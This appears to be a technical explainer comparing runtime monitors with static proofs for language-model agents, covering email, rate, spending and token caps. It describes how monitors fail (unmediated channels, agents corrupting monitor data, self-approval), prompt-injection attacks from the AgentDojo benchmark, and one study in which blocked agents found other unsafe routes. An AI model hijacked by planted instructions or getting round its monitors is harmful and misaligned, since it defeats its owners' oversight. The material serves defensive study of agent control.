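# Runtime limits on resource use, action rates and visible state for learned agents, compared with static verification

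## What a runtime check and a static proof each show

A runtime limit on a software agent is a rule that a separate program applies while the agent works, such as a cap on spending, a maximum number of actions per minute, or a list of the records the agent may change. The program monitors the agent's actions and can stop it, but has no information about how the agent reaches its decisions. In static verification, engineers prove mathematically before deployment that the agent cannot break the rule in any situation their model covers.

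The choice between the two is hardest for learned agents. A learned agent chooses its actions with a policy, which is a function produced by training. The policy receives an observation and chooses an action, something outside the policy carries the action out, and the result becomes part of the next observation. For a language-model agent, the actions are mostly calls to tools such as a database or a payment service. For a vehicle, they are steering and braking commands. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) gives a physical example, a robotic copilot in an aircraft, and a software example, an assistant that collects details from seminar organisers, writes announcements of next week's talks and mails them to a list, all without human supervision.

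Suppose a trained language model runs the mailing assistant, and its owner's only rule is that it may send at most five emails per run.

### Traces and the rules over them

Each run produces a trace, which is its sequence of events, such as actions, results and clock ticks. A short trace for the assistant would be reading the calendar, receiving three talks, sending an email and receiving a confirmation. *Soteria* (2026), which combines verified planning with runtime enforcement for language-model agents, records each step as a tool, its arguments and the result. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) also includes the messages between user and model. A monitor is a program outside the policy that reads the trace and checks it against a stated rule. The paper's monitors neither observe nor constrain the model's internal reasoning.

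Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues point out in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that the choice of which events to record in the trace determines which rules anyone can state. If a message to forty people is recorded as one "send" event, a limit of five sends allows two hundred deliveries.

Three terms describe the rules themselves:

- An invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment of a run. Example: the number of emails sent so far is at most five.
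- A safety property is a requirement whose every violation shows in a finite part of the trace, and which nothing later in the trace can repair. Example: no announcement goes out before the organiser has confirmed the talk.
- A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Example: the announcement eventually goes out.

Every invariant is a safety property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the exact definitions. Let σ be a complete run, treated as infinite (a run that stops repeats its last state forever), let σᵢ be its first i states, and let P be the set of runs that comply. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that every run that begins with σᵢ is outside P. In the email example, σᵢ ends with the sixth email, which no continuation can unsend. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued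 into a run in P. The assistant could still send the announcement however long it has put it off, so no finite trace violates the requirement.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Send the announcement, using at most five emails" combines the liveness property that the announcement is eventually sent with the safety property that no more than five emails are used. Adding a deadline turns the liveness part into a safety property. "Send the announcement by noon on Friday" is already violated by any trace in which noon has passed with no announcement.

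### Five emails, counted or proved

The runtime version of the five-email rule is a counter between the assistant and the mail server. It starts at zero. If the count is below five when a request to send arrives, the counter adds one and forwards the request. If the count is five, it rejects the request and returns an error. The count never passes five, and it rises by one before each email leaves, so at most five emails leave. This argument doesn't depend on the policy, so it would still hold if the owner replaced the language model with a larger one or with a random number generator.

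The runtime check does depend on every email passing through the counter, a condition known as complete mediation. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) lists the ways a monitor of this kind fails: it cannot observe some relevant action, it cannot manipulate one, or the monitored program corrupts the monitor's code or data. For the mailing assistant, examples might be a second mail account, a message already handed to the server, and write access to the file that stores the count. The order of operations also matters, because if the counter went up only after the mail server confirmed delivery, two simultaneous requests could both arrive while the count stood at four, and both would pass. Counting each email before sending it prevents this, with the small drawback that an email the server then rejects still uses up one of the five.

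The static version uses a proof instead of a counter. Engineers model the assistant and its surroundings and prove that, for every input and every tool reply, the policy never attempts a sixth email. Because the limit is a safety property, the proof rests on an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and implies the limit. For a hand-written loop that sends one email on each of five passes, the proof takes a line or two. For a learned policy, each step is a pass through the trained network, and the tool replies include any text that a calendar entry or a stranger's email might contain. The proof has to connect the network's numerical parameters to the number of emails already sent, across all of those inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls whole-system static verification currently impractical for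 pipelines that contain a large language model.

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) uses formal languages to compare the difficulty of the two methods. A runtime check tests whether one word, the observed trace, belongs to the set of permitted words. Model checking, an automatic kind of static verification applied mainly to systems with finitely many states, determines whether every word the system can produce belongs to that set. For nondeterministic finite automata, a simple class of abstract machine, checking one word needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. Checking every word is PSPACE-complete, and every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

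The harder proof rules out even an attempt to send a sixth email, whereas the counter only stops that email from leaving, and the assistant may keep trying. The counter's guarantee still holds for every run, because the argument for it assumes nothing about the order or number of requests. That argument is itself a small static proof, about a few lines of counter code instead of a neural network.

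A static proof covers the model the engineers wrote. Rueß notes that proofs over abstract models can miss defects in the implementation, for instance when the model uses exact rational numbers but the computer uses rounded floating-point ones. Leucker and Schallhart recommend monitoring even proved properties in safety-critical systems, as a double check.

### Reporting a violation and preventing one

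If the counter reads a copy of the mail server's log instead of sitting in front of the server, it raises an alarm when the sixth email appears. This is runtime verification, which checks the trace of an actual run against a formal rule while the run goes on. When the counter sits in front of the server, it can refuse a request under the same rule, which is runtime enforcement. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for procedural rules on tool-using agents, uses one specification language both to score recorded traces and to block tool calls as they happen.

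Runtime verification alone typically observes a run without changing it. Leucker and Schallhart argue that its monitors need at least three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. For the five-email rule, the verdict is inconclusive from the first email to the fifth and becomes false at the sixth. It cannot become true while the assistant can still send email, so five emails without an alarm don't show whether the assistant will break the rule later.

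How late an alarm comes depends on how the monitor and the agent run together. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish offline monitoring, where the analysis starts after the run has ended, from synchronous monitoring, where the system waits after each event until the monitor has processed it, and asynchronous monitoring, where the system carries on while the monitor catches up. Asynchronous monitoring adds less overhead but may detect violations late. Even an instant alarm is too late to stop an email if the trace records the email only once it has been sent. To prevent the email from going out, the monitor must check the request to send it before that request takes effect.

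Kekatos and colleagues ran a standard monitor over recordings from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions planted in emails or web pages try to hijack a tool-using agent. The monitor checked five general rules, such as "no payment without an earlier approval". Among 1,931 successful attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o, it flagged a violation before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. In the 17.7%, a monitor that checks each call before it runs could have stopped the harmful one, while a monitor that reads the log afterward could only have recorded it. The recordings don't show what the agent would have tried after a refusal, and Kekatos and colleagues leave that question to later work.

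Published usage is looser than these definitions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and had to separate systems that observe and report from those that observe and intervene, because the source papers commonly call both "runtime monitoring". A product description that promises "runtime monitoring" may also mean either. Bartocci and colleagues concede that their own field has not agreed on its terms.

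### Soundness and transparency

Enforcement works if the monitor is both sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if everything it outputs obeys the rule. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of the agent's actions whenever the agent would have obeyed the rule anyway. Ligatti and colleagues treat both as necessary, and *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes the pair as the most widely used definition of enforcement.

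Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A monitor that refuses every email satisfies a limit of "at most five". Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement that guarantees only soundness "conservative", and observe that a conservative monitor can enforce any property by emitting nothing, which is rarely useful.

Transparency has a strict form, "precise" enforcement, and a relaxed form, "effective" enforcement. Precise enforcement requires the monitor to pass on each action of a compliant run before it processes the next. Effective enforcement also allows the monitor to output an equivalent sequence, such as one that omits a redundant second command to close the same file. An agent that needs each tool's reply before it can choose its next step usually requires precise enforcement, because it would be left waiting if the monitor held back its requests.

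Whether the email counter is transparent depends on what the rule counts. If the rule limits send requests, the counter is transparent because it passes the first five unchanged and refuses only the sixth. If the rule limits delivered emails and the server has rejected one, the counter will block a sixth request that would have been only the fifth delivery. This is a false refusal, meaning that the counter blocks an action that would have stayed within the limit.

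*Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) points out that the definition is also incomplete, because transparency protects only systems that comply and places no limit on what a monitor may do to one that does not. A monitor that responded to the sixth email by permanently cutting off the assistant's access to its calendar, files and the web would still count as sound and transparent. The paper therefore adds a requirement called "eventual transparency", which also limits interference with violating systems.

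Neither criterion tests whether the rule was a good one. In the AgentDojo recordings, the five general rules also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), including 79.2% of those on banking tasks. The monitor applied the rules correctly, but the recordings contain no approval events, so "no payment without an approval" flagged every payment, and ordinary banking tasks involve payments. Kekatos and colleagues judge the result fit for sorting cases for human review but not for blocking. A limit on the number of emails is much easier to get right, because the trace already contains everything it depends on.

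### Three kinds of limit

The limits in the following cases fall into three groups, and the mailing assistant can illustrate all of them. The first group, cumulative resource use, covers totals that only grow, such as money spent, tokens (the units of text a language model reads or writes) or the five emails. The monitor needs a running sum of these totals.

A rate limit might allow the assistant five emails an hour. Kekatos and colleagues use a similar rule for physical devices, allowing at most three actuations in six hours. To enforce the email limit, the monitor needs a trustworthy clock and enough memory to store the times of the last five emails. It can then refuse a new email if the oldest of those five was sent less than an hour ago. Plain temporal logic, the usual notation for rules about the order of events, has no arithmetic. As *SoK* notes, expressing a rate limit over a rolling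 window requires either a finite encoding or a richer language that can compute with numbers.

The third group concerns state that is visible outside the agent. For example, a rule might let the assistant add subscribers to the mailing list but not delete them, or write only to addresses already on the list. Such rules depend on the contents of a record as well as on a count, so the monitor must be able to read that record reliably. Rules about the meaning of free text, such as a ban on misleading announcements, fall outside all three groups. According to Kekatos and colleagues, monitors that check only the structure of a trace cannot check these rules.

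In each group a monitor can work without any analysis of the policy. Leucker and Schallhart note that runtime verification applies to black-box systems for which no model exists, and Rueß notes that it needs no adaptation for learned components. However, enforcing a limit does not show that the agent does its job within it. Dantas and colleagues report one study of agents handling transactions in which enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The result has not yet been replicated. Blocking an action can also cause harm. An unsent email is usually a nuisance, but a vehicle whose steering command has been blocked still has to do something in the next tenth of a second. An operator's gains and losses from leaving the policy unanalysed depend first on which limits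 a monitor can enforce from the actions alone.

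## Which limits can be enforced by watching actions alone

The email counter works because a sixth email is a single event that the monitor can intercept and refuse. Many reasonable rules have no single event that a monitor could refuse. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce when it knows only what a program has done so far and what it is about to do next. Schneider calls such a rule a "security policy", which is different from the learned policy that chooses an agent's actions.

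### Schneider's theorem

Schneider considers mechanisms that observe the steps of a running program and halt it when it is about to break a rule. This class includes firewalls and most operating-system protections, but excludes compilers and theorem provers because they analyse the program's text to learn about all its possible runs.

A halting monitor sees one run, cannot look ahead, and has to act after a finite time. Each handicap puts a condition on the rules it can enforce:

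1. The rule judges each run by itself. Whether a run complies cannot depend on what the program would have done in some other run.
2. Once a finite trace has broken the rule, every continuation of that trace breaks it too. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule has already broken it after finitely many steps. Otherwise there would be no moment at which to halt the program.

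Any rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce a liveness property such as "the announcement eventually goes out", because no finite trace can violate such a property.

A gateway in front of an agent usually refuses a forbidden action and returns an error, and the agent continues. Schneider also considered this variant and concluded that letting a monitor choose between halting the program and notifying it of the refusal does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

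### A security automaton at work

Schneider describes each enforceable rule by a security automaton, which has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a transition function that gives the permitted next states for each event. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. Before each step, it looks for a matching transition. If it finds one, it lets the step proceed and updates the state; otherwise, it halts the program.

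Schneider's first example prohibits sending any message after reading a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and starts in the first. Suppose a program sends a message, reads a file, does a calculation and tries to send a second message. The first message leaves the state unchanged. Reading the file moves the automaton to "file read", which still permits the calculation. That state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor halts the program before the second message is sent. It would do so even if the message were harmless, because the rule depends only on the order of events.

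The five-email counter is an automaton with six states, one for each count from zero to five. An automaton that tracks total spending needs many more. Schneider's definition allows infinitely many states. A real monitor has finite memory, but he expects practical rules to need only a modest amount.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to agents that use tools. A gate that checks each tool call before it runs, and cannot take a call back, enforces exactly the safety properties whose permitted traces it can recognise with the state it stores. The only exception is a rule that no run could satisfy. One of Ray's examples caps the money an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day, and compares the counter plus the new amount with the cap. Another example, a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access,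 needs two states.

Ray also includes a rule that the assistant must never email personal data to an address outside an approved list. The automaton for this rule is trivial, but it relies on a fallible classifier to judge the text of the email. Ray's theorem therefore guarantees only that the gate acts correctly given the classifier's output. To measure the effect of relying on a classifier, Ray had 23 language-model judges score 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attacks. With a threshold calibrated to miss at most 10% of attacks, the judge based on Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. A larger sample might give a lower figure, because the small number of attacks forced a cautious threshold.

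### Why information flow falls outside

A rule against leaking information fails the condition that each run can be judged by itself. Suppose the mailing assistant can read its owner's calendar and must not reveal whether the owner has a medical appointment. One version always mails the announcements at nine. Another mails them at nine on days with an appointment and at ten on other days. On a day with an appointment, both versions produce the same trace, so a monitor cannot tell them apart from that trace, even though only the second version leaks.

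Schneider makes the same point with sets of runs. If a rule judges runs one at a time, removing some runs from a compliant program leaves it compliant. This does not hold for rules about information flow. The set of all conceivable runs leaks nothing, because every secret occurs in it with every output, but a smaller set in which certain outputs occur only with certain secrets does leak. A monitor can therefore create a leak by blocking actions. If the assistant chose at random between mailing at nine and at ten, and a monitor blocked the nine o'clock mailing on days without an appointment, a mailing at nine would reveal an appointment.

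A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that excludes leaks along with some harmless behaviour. A crude example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) enforces a finer rule on coding agents by attaching a sensitivity label to each file. In its running example, an agent uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and tries to upload it again. Although the two upload commands are identical, the monitor permits the first and refuses the second, because copying passed the inventory's label on to the report.

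The labels are conservative. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the monitor treats data as having moved between them, whether or not it did. Sistla and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks of coding agents. Among runs whose actions it could trace, the system blocked every attack and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Those figures exclude attacks through untraced services, such as background programs and databases, and attacks that broke no rule about data flow.

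Removing runs never breaks a safety property, so an operator can put several monitors in a row, each with its own rule, and the combination enforces all the rules at once. Schneider recommends building complex rules this way, from simple automata joined by "and". For example, a counter for emails and a check against deleting subscribers can be written separately. The order in which monitors update their state can still cause false refusals. If one monitor counts a request that the next one refuses, the request uses up part of an allowance even though the action never happened.

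### Events that a monitor cannot stop

A halting monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them. Schneider's counterexample is a guarantee that no user waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Like the Friday deadline for the announcement, this is a safety property, but the monitor cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit counts the program's execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the step that would exceed the limit.

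Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into a complete test. They divide events into two groups. A controllable event is one that the monitor can prevent, such as a login. An observable-only event is one that the monitor sees but cannot prevent, such as a clock tick. They then compare two rules that look much alike:

- After a failure, no login may occur for at least three time units.
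- After a request, a delivery must occur within three time units, unless the system stops first.

Both are safety properties. In the formal version, the system emits a tick for every time unit, and time never stops. The monitor can prevent logins, requests and deliveries, but it can only observe ticks and failures.

To enforce the login rule, the monitor starts counting ticks when it detects a failure and blocks every login until it has counted four, because the formal rule still forbids a login after the third tick. Another failure restarts the count. The monitor never needs to prevent a failure or a tick, because only a login can break the rule.

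The delivery rule differs because the event that breaks it is a tick, which the monitor cannot prevent. A trace with one request followed by three ticks still complies, because a delivery could arrive before the fourth tick. If the fourth tick comes first, the trace breaks the rule. Refusing the original request would have avoided the violation, but the monitor would then also refuse requests that the system was going to deliver on time, which would make it sound but not transparent.

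Basin and colleagues prove that a rule is enforceable, soundly and transparently, exactly when it meets three requirements. First, every violating run must have a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant and that does not end in an event the monitor can observe but not prevent. Second, a program must be able to decide whether a finite trace can still be continued into a compliant run. Third, the empty trace must comply, since the monitor cannot prevent a violation that exists before the first event.

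For a rule written as a deterministic finite automaton, the crucial check is whether a compliant run can reach a state from which an observable-only event leads to rejection. The automaton for the delivery rule has such a state, after the third tick. Deciding enforceability is PSPACE-complete for finite automata in general, as is checking every word in the comparison by Leucker and Schallhart. For pushdown automata, which add an unbounded stack, no algorithm can decide enforceability in every case.

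Whether a monitor can enforce a rule depends on the system as well as on the rule. Basin and colleagues give the example of a system that must undo its previous steps, in reverse order, whenever a failure occurs. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure halfway through the undoing would break the rule.

### Rate limits, deadlines and bills

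Neither Schneider nor Basin and colleagues discuss learned agents. What follows applies their distinction to agents and is not a claim of either paper.

A limit of five emails an hour has the same structure as the login rule. Clock ticks are observable-only, but they can't break the limit because they only make old emails drop out of the last hour. Only sending an email can break it, and the monitor controls sending. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that reach their tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol, includes a rule of this kind. The monitor suppresses tool calls above a threshold within a time window.

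Refusing actions cannot enforce a minimum rate, such as "at least one email an hour". This limit is broken when the clock reaches an hour without an email, and refusing other actions cannot produce the missing one. The same is true of a response deadline, such as "answer every organiser within an hour".

A monitor can meet a deadline if it can perform the required action itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), a paper on automatic enforcement of data-protection law, therefore classifies events by whether a monitor can observe, suppress or cause them. If the monitor in front of the mailing assistant can send a standard reply after 59 minutes, it can meet the one-hour deadline for every policy. Whether a standard reply counts as an answer depends on how the owner wrote the rule.

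Cost caps fall between these cases. Say an owner allows the assistant $10 for paid services, and it has spent $9 when it requests another search whose price is unknown. If the monitor forwards the request and a $2 bill arrives, the total exceeds the cap. The bill's arrival is observable-only, and refusing the bill would not cancel the debt. If the monitor refuses the request and the search would have cost 50 cents, it has made a false refusal. No monitor can avoid both errors without further information.

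That information is a quote, an upper bound on what an action can cost, fixed before the action is sent. With a quote of $2, the monitor can calculate before dispatch that the search might bring the total to $11, and block it. The monitor now acts on the request, which is controllable, instead of the bill. For a bank transfer, the quote is the amount in the request, if the bank adds no fee. For a call to a language model, it has to be computed from the length of the input and a limit on the output.

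Some systems measure each action's resource use only after the action finishes, and stop the agent once the total has passed the cap. The total can then exceed the cap by as much as the last action used, or by as much as all the actions under way used together if there were several. An operator who wants to know the largest possible overshoot in advance still needs an upper bound on each action's use before it runs.

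### Why a blocking counter keeps its cap for every policy

Let B be the cap, and let R be the monitor's running total, which starts at zero. Each request arrives with a quote q, which is zero or more. In one indivisible step, the monitor checks whether R + q is at most B and, if so, adds q to R. It then forwards the request. If R + q exceeds B, the monitor refuses the request and leaves R unchanged. When the bill c for a forwarded request arrives, the monitor replaces q with c in the total, a step called settlement.

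The claim is that actual spending never exceeds B, whatever policy drives the agent. The proof has two steps.

First, R never exceeds B. R starts at zero, and the monitor forwards a request only after checking that the new value of R would be at most B. Settlement changes R by c − q, which is never positive because a valid quote q is at least as large as the bill c. No other event changes R, so by induction R stays at or below B along the whole trace.

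Second, actual spending never exceeds R. Every request that costs money has passed through the monitor, so R contains an entry for it. That entry is the actual cost if the bill has arrived, and otherwise the quote, which is at least as large as what the request has cost so far. Adding up the entries gives spending ≤ R ≤ B.

This argument, like the one for the five-email counter, requires no assumptions about the policy. That counter is the special case in which every quote equals one and there is no settlement.

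The proof establishes soundness but not transparency with respect to the bills, because the monitor enforces the stricter rule that settled costs and open quotes together stay within B. The looser the quotes, the more often the monitor refuses a request whose bill would have fitted within B.

Four premises carry the proof, and each can fail in practice.

The monitor must intercept every action that costs money, a requirement called complete mediation. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and some hidden, and that the rule must cover them all. Sistla and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that makes network requests inside a Python script, which a filter that reads only the command line would miss. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an enforcement framework for groups of agents, and its guarantee also assumes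 complete mediation and faithful observation.

The quote must be valid for each request. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, proves a similar bound for language-model calls, assuming that the provider respects the requested limit on output. Khan found that this assumption fails for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit does not cover. The bound also depends on the provider reporting its charges truthfully. If a provider reports less than it later invoices, settlement lowers R too far, and the cap holds only for the reported sum.

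Updates must be atomic, so that no second request can come between the check and the reservation. When Khan ran several agents against one budget, an unprotected counter exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while a counter with a proper lock exceeded it in none of 30. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents under access and resource controls, therefore separates a preliminary check, which rejects a request that cannot fit but reserves nothing, from a reservation, which records the maximum use before dispatch. If the system cannot tell afterward whether a request took effect, and has no better measurement, it charges the full reservation. Refunding it after a timeout would invalidate the proof, because the request might still be billed.

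Finally, the monitor's code must carry out the steps above correctly, the agent must be unable to change R, and a restart must not reset R to zero while the same cap still applies. The counter takes only a few lines of code, but it depends on other software. In their system, Sistla and colleagues have to trust the operating-system kernel, the layer that traces system calls, the network proxy and the compiler, among other components. Khan proves nothing about the compiled program and leaves its behaviour as an open conjecture, supported by tests.

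### Monitors that hold back or insert actions

Schneider's theorem concerns monitors that stop a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study a stronger kind, the edit automaton, which can also suppress actions the program attempts and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had taken place, then release them once the series complies with the policy.

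An edit automaton can hold back actions and release them later, which lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, a rule might require any program that does anything to eventually write an audit record. A halting monitor can't enforce this rule, because at every moment the record might still come. An edit automaton holds back every action until the program writes the record, then releases the record along with the actions before it. If the program never writes the record, the automaton releases nothing, and a run with no actions complies with the rule.

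Ligatti and colleagues call the rules that this method can enforce infinite renewal properties. An infinite run complies with such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. A compliant run therefore keeps returning to a point where the monitor can safely release the actions it has held back. Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, and so is any rule that treats a run as a sequence of complete transactions. A rule that every opened resource must eventually be closed is not one when there are several resources, because a program can always open a new resource before it closes the previous one. Each resource then gets closed, but they are never all closed at the same time.

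The method works only for actions that can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that must receive the reply to an email before it takes its next step. The monitor cannot hold back that email and let the program continue as if it had been sent. Ray proves that the same difficulty affects the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton enforces the rule by holding each payment until the confirmation appears, but a gate that must decide on the payment at once cannot enforce it. If the gate lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have followed. Allowing the gate to replace the payment with a different action does not help.

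*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* similarly concludes that an editing monitor can limit how long a program keeps a protected resource only if it can control every action between acquiring and releasing the resource.

File changes are much easier to hold back than payments. Sistla and colleagues run each command of a coding agent on a temporary copy of the file system and hold its outgoing network requests at a proxy. If the observed effects comply, the system makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests; otherwise, it discards both.

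A simpler use of insertion is to request the user's confirmation before any high-risk operation. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* has the monitor do this even if the agent tries to approve the operation itself. The monitor must be able to perform the action it inserts, and Ligatti and colleagues note that it may lack, for example, a secret key that the action requires.

### Verdicts on twelve rules

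The table applies these results to twelve example rules, assuming complete mediation and a correct monitor.

| Rule | Event that breaks it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Send at most five emails per run | A send request | Enforceable by blocking |
| Send at most five emails in any hour | A send request | Enforceable by blocking, with a trusted clock |
| No login within three time units of a failure | A login | Enforceable by blocking |
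| Send nothing after the user revokes access | A send request | Enforceable by blocking; the monitor only has to observe the revocation |
| Delete no subscriber from the mailing list | A deletion request | Enforceable by blocking |
| Keep the mailing list below 1,000 names, although strangers can join through a web form | A sign-up, which does not pass through the assistant | Not enforceable by a monitor on the assistant alone |
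| Spend at most $10 on paid services | The arrival of a bill | Enforceable only with a valid quote before dispatch |
| Answer every request within an hour | A clock tick | Not enforceable by blocking; enforceable if the monitor can send an acceptable answer itself |
| Follow every payment with a confirmation, eventually | None in any finite trace | Not enforceable by blocking; enforceable by holding payments back, if they can wait |
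| Reveal nothing about the owner's medical appointments | None in any single run, since a leak shows only when runs are compared | Not enforceable exactly; a stricter rule on labelled data is enforceable, with false refusals |
| Email no personal data to unapproved addresses | A send request, judged by its text | Only as reliable as the classifier that reads the text |
| Keep a vehicle at least two metres from every obstacle | A movement that follows from earlier commands | Not enforceable from the commands alone; the monitor needs a model of physical motion |

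## A token cap on a single language-model agent

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token for both input and output. An agent usually sends its instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far with every call, so a long calendar entry that the mailing assistant reads once can count as input again in every later call. An owner can limit the expense by capping the total tokens, input plus output, that one run may use.

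The monitor can count the input tokens before a call because the text already exists. The length of the reply isn't known in advance, but the monitor can set a maximum, and the provider cuts the reply off at that point.

Suppose the cap is 100,000 tokens and the assistant has used 92,000. Its next call has 6,000 tokens of input and a reply limit of 4,000.

### Checking after the call

The simplest monitor adds up the token usage that the provider reports and stops the run once the total reaches the cap. Here the total is 92,000, so the monitor allows the call. If the model writes the full 4,000 tokens, the call uses 10,000 and the run ends at 102,000, which is 2,000 over the cap.

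The overshoot would have been larger if the total before the call had been 99,999 tokens. The monitor would still have allowed the same call, and the run would have ended at 109,999. Let B be the cap, S the total before the last call, and c the tokens that call uses. If the agent makes one call at a time, the run ends at S + c. The monitor allows the call only if S < B, so the final total is less than B + c and the overshoot is less than c.

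Some current products work this way. Docker's agent software checks its limits between turns, and a run can overshoot by at most the turn in progress, according to the manual page *Budget*. The sample stop message shows $0.0312 spent against a limit of $0.03. Avilla's *Budgets* (2026) demonstrates a similar cap on agents hosted by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The cap was set low, at ten cents, so that the research agent would stop quickly, and the agent had spent twelve cents when it stopped.

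The amount of overshoot depends on the last call, not on the cap. Two cents is 20% of this cap but would be 0.2% of a $10 cap. Checking after each call may be good enough for an owner whose calls are small compared with the cap, and it never blocks a call while the total is still below the limit.

Docker advises users to leave a little headroom. To guarantee the cap, the headroom has to be as large as the largest possible call. If no call can use more than 10,000 tokens, a monitor that stops the run at 90,000 will keep it under 100,000. But that monitor would also stop the assistant at 92,000 even if the next call could use at most 3,000. An owner who can bound each call separately can allow that call and still guarantee the cap.

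### Reserving a quote before the call

A monitor that reserves tokens before each call computes this call's quote, 6,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 tokens, and adds it to the 92,000 already used. The result is 102,000, so the monitor refuses the call and the total stays at 92,000. *BOSS* (2026), which samples several answers to a question and selects one, uses the same test. It makes a call only if the tokens already used, the prompt and the reply limit together fit within the budget.

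Preventing the overshoot causes false refusals, where a call is refused even though it would have stayed within the cap. If the model would have written only 1,000 tokens, the refused call would have used 7,000 and brought the run to 99,000.

| Reply the model would write | Tokens the call would use | Result with after-call checking | Result with reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7,000 | Total of 99,000 | False refusal |
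| 2,000 | 8,000 | Total of 100,000, exactly the cap | False refusal |
| 4,000 | 10,000 | Total of 102,000, an overshoot of 2,000 | Correct refusal |

The monitor could instead lower the reply limit to 2,000 tokens, which would reduce the projected total to 8,000 and allow the call. But the reply might stop halfway through a sentence or a tool request, and the assistant would then have used its last tokens on unusable output.

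OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) addresses the same problem in dollars, with made-up prices. A support agent has a budget of $0.02, and each of its requests has 1,200 input tokens and a limit of 250 output tokens. The controller prices input at the highest rate, $8 per million tokens, and output at $20 per million, so the quote for each request is (1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146. The first request costs only $0.01, because some of its input qualifies for lower prices and the reply is shorter than the limit. The controller then has $0.01 left and rejects a second request with the same quote, although the two would have fit the budget exactly if the second had also cost $0.01.

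Systems differ in what they do after a refusal. OpenAI's example stops. *BOSS* returns the most common answer among its existing samples, if any are usable. A stop in Docker's software is final, whereas Anthropic's hosted agents pause and keep their files. In Avilla's demonstration, the agent paused before it had written anything. After the cap went up to $5, it continued from the same point and finished its report at a total cost of $1.83.

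### What can make a quote too low

The reply limit bounds the output part of a quote, except where a provider charges for hidden reasoning tokens beyond that limit. For the input, Anthropic's *Token counting* describes a service that counts a request's tokens before the agent sends it. The service doesn't support most of Anthropic's server-side tools, such as web search, or its connector to outside tool servers, and it rejects requests that use them. For those requests, a monitor gets the token count only with the response, so it needs some other upper bound or has to go back to checking after the call.

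In May 2026, Anthropic described an advance token count as an estimate that could differ slightly from the actual input count, so a careful quote includes a margin.

The quote must also use the same unit as the limit. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* describes a usage quota that, for some models, counts each output token as five. When a request starts, the system deducts the input plus the reply limit without applying that weight. In one example, the input is 4,000 tokens and the reply limit is 1,250, so the system initially deducts 5,250. The model then writes 1,000 tokens, which brings the final deduction to 4,000 + 5 × 1,000 = 9,000. An upper bound would have been 4,000 + 5 × 1,250 = 10,250. The quota limits the rate of use, and customers pay only for actual tokens, but a spending cap that reserved tokens the same way would not reliably prevent overspending.

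If client software automatically retries a request that seems to have failed, the provider may charge for both attempts even though the monitor reserved tokens for only one. OpenAI's controller runs only if the user turns automatic retries off. *Agent libOS* reserves tokens for one "logical" call that may involve several attempts, and warns that its counters do not represent the provider's bill.

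A dollar cap requires correct prices as well as correct token counts. Docker's software treats a model without price data as free, although it displays a warning. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, estimates total cost from a price table on the user's machine, and the estimate can differ from the actual bill. OpenAI's controller leaves out separate charges for hosted tools. A token cap doesn't depend on prices, but it doesn't limit what the agent spends on anything other than tokens.

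### The four stages of BA-Agent

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) build reservation into a complete system, BA-Agent. They designed it for cases where an outsider tries to waste an agent's tokens through the material the agent reads.

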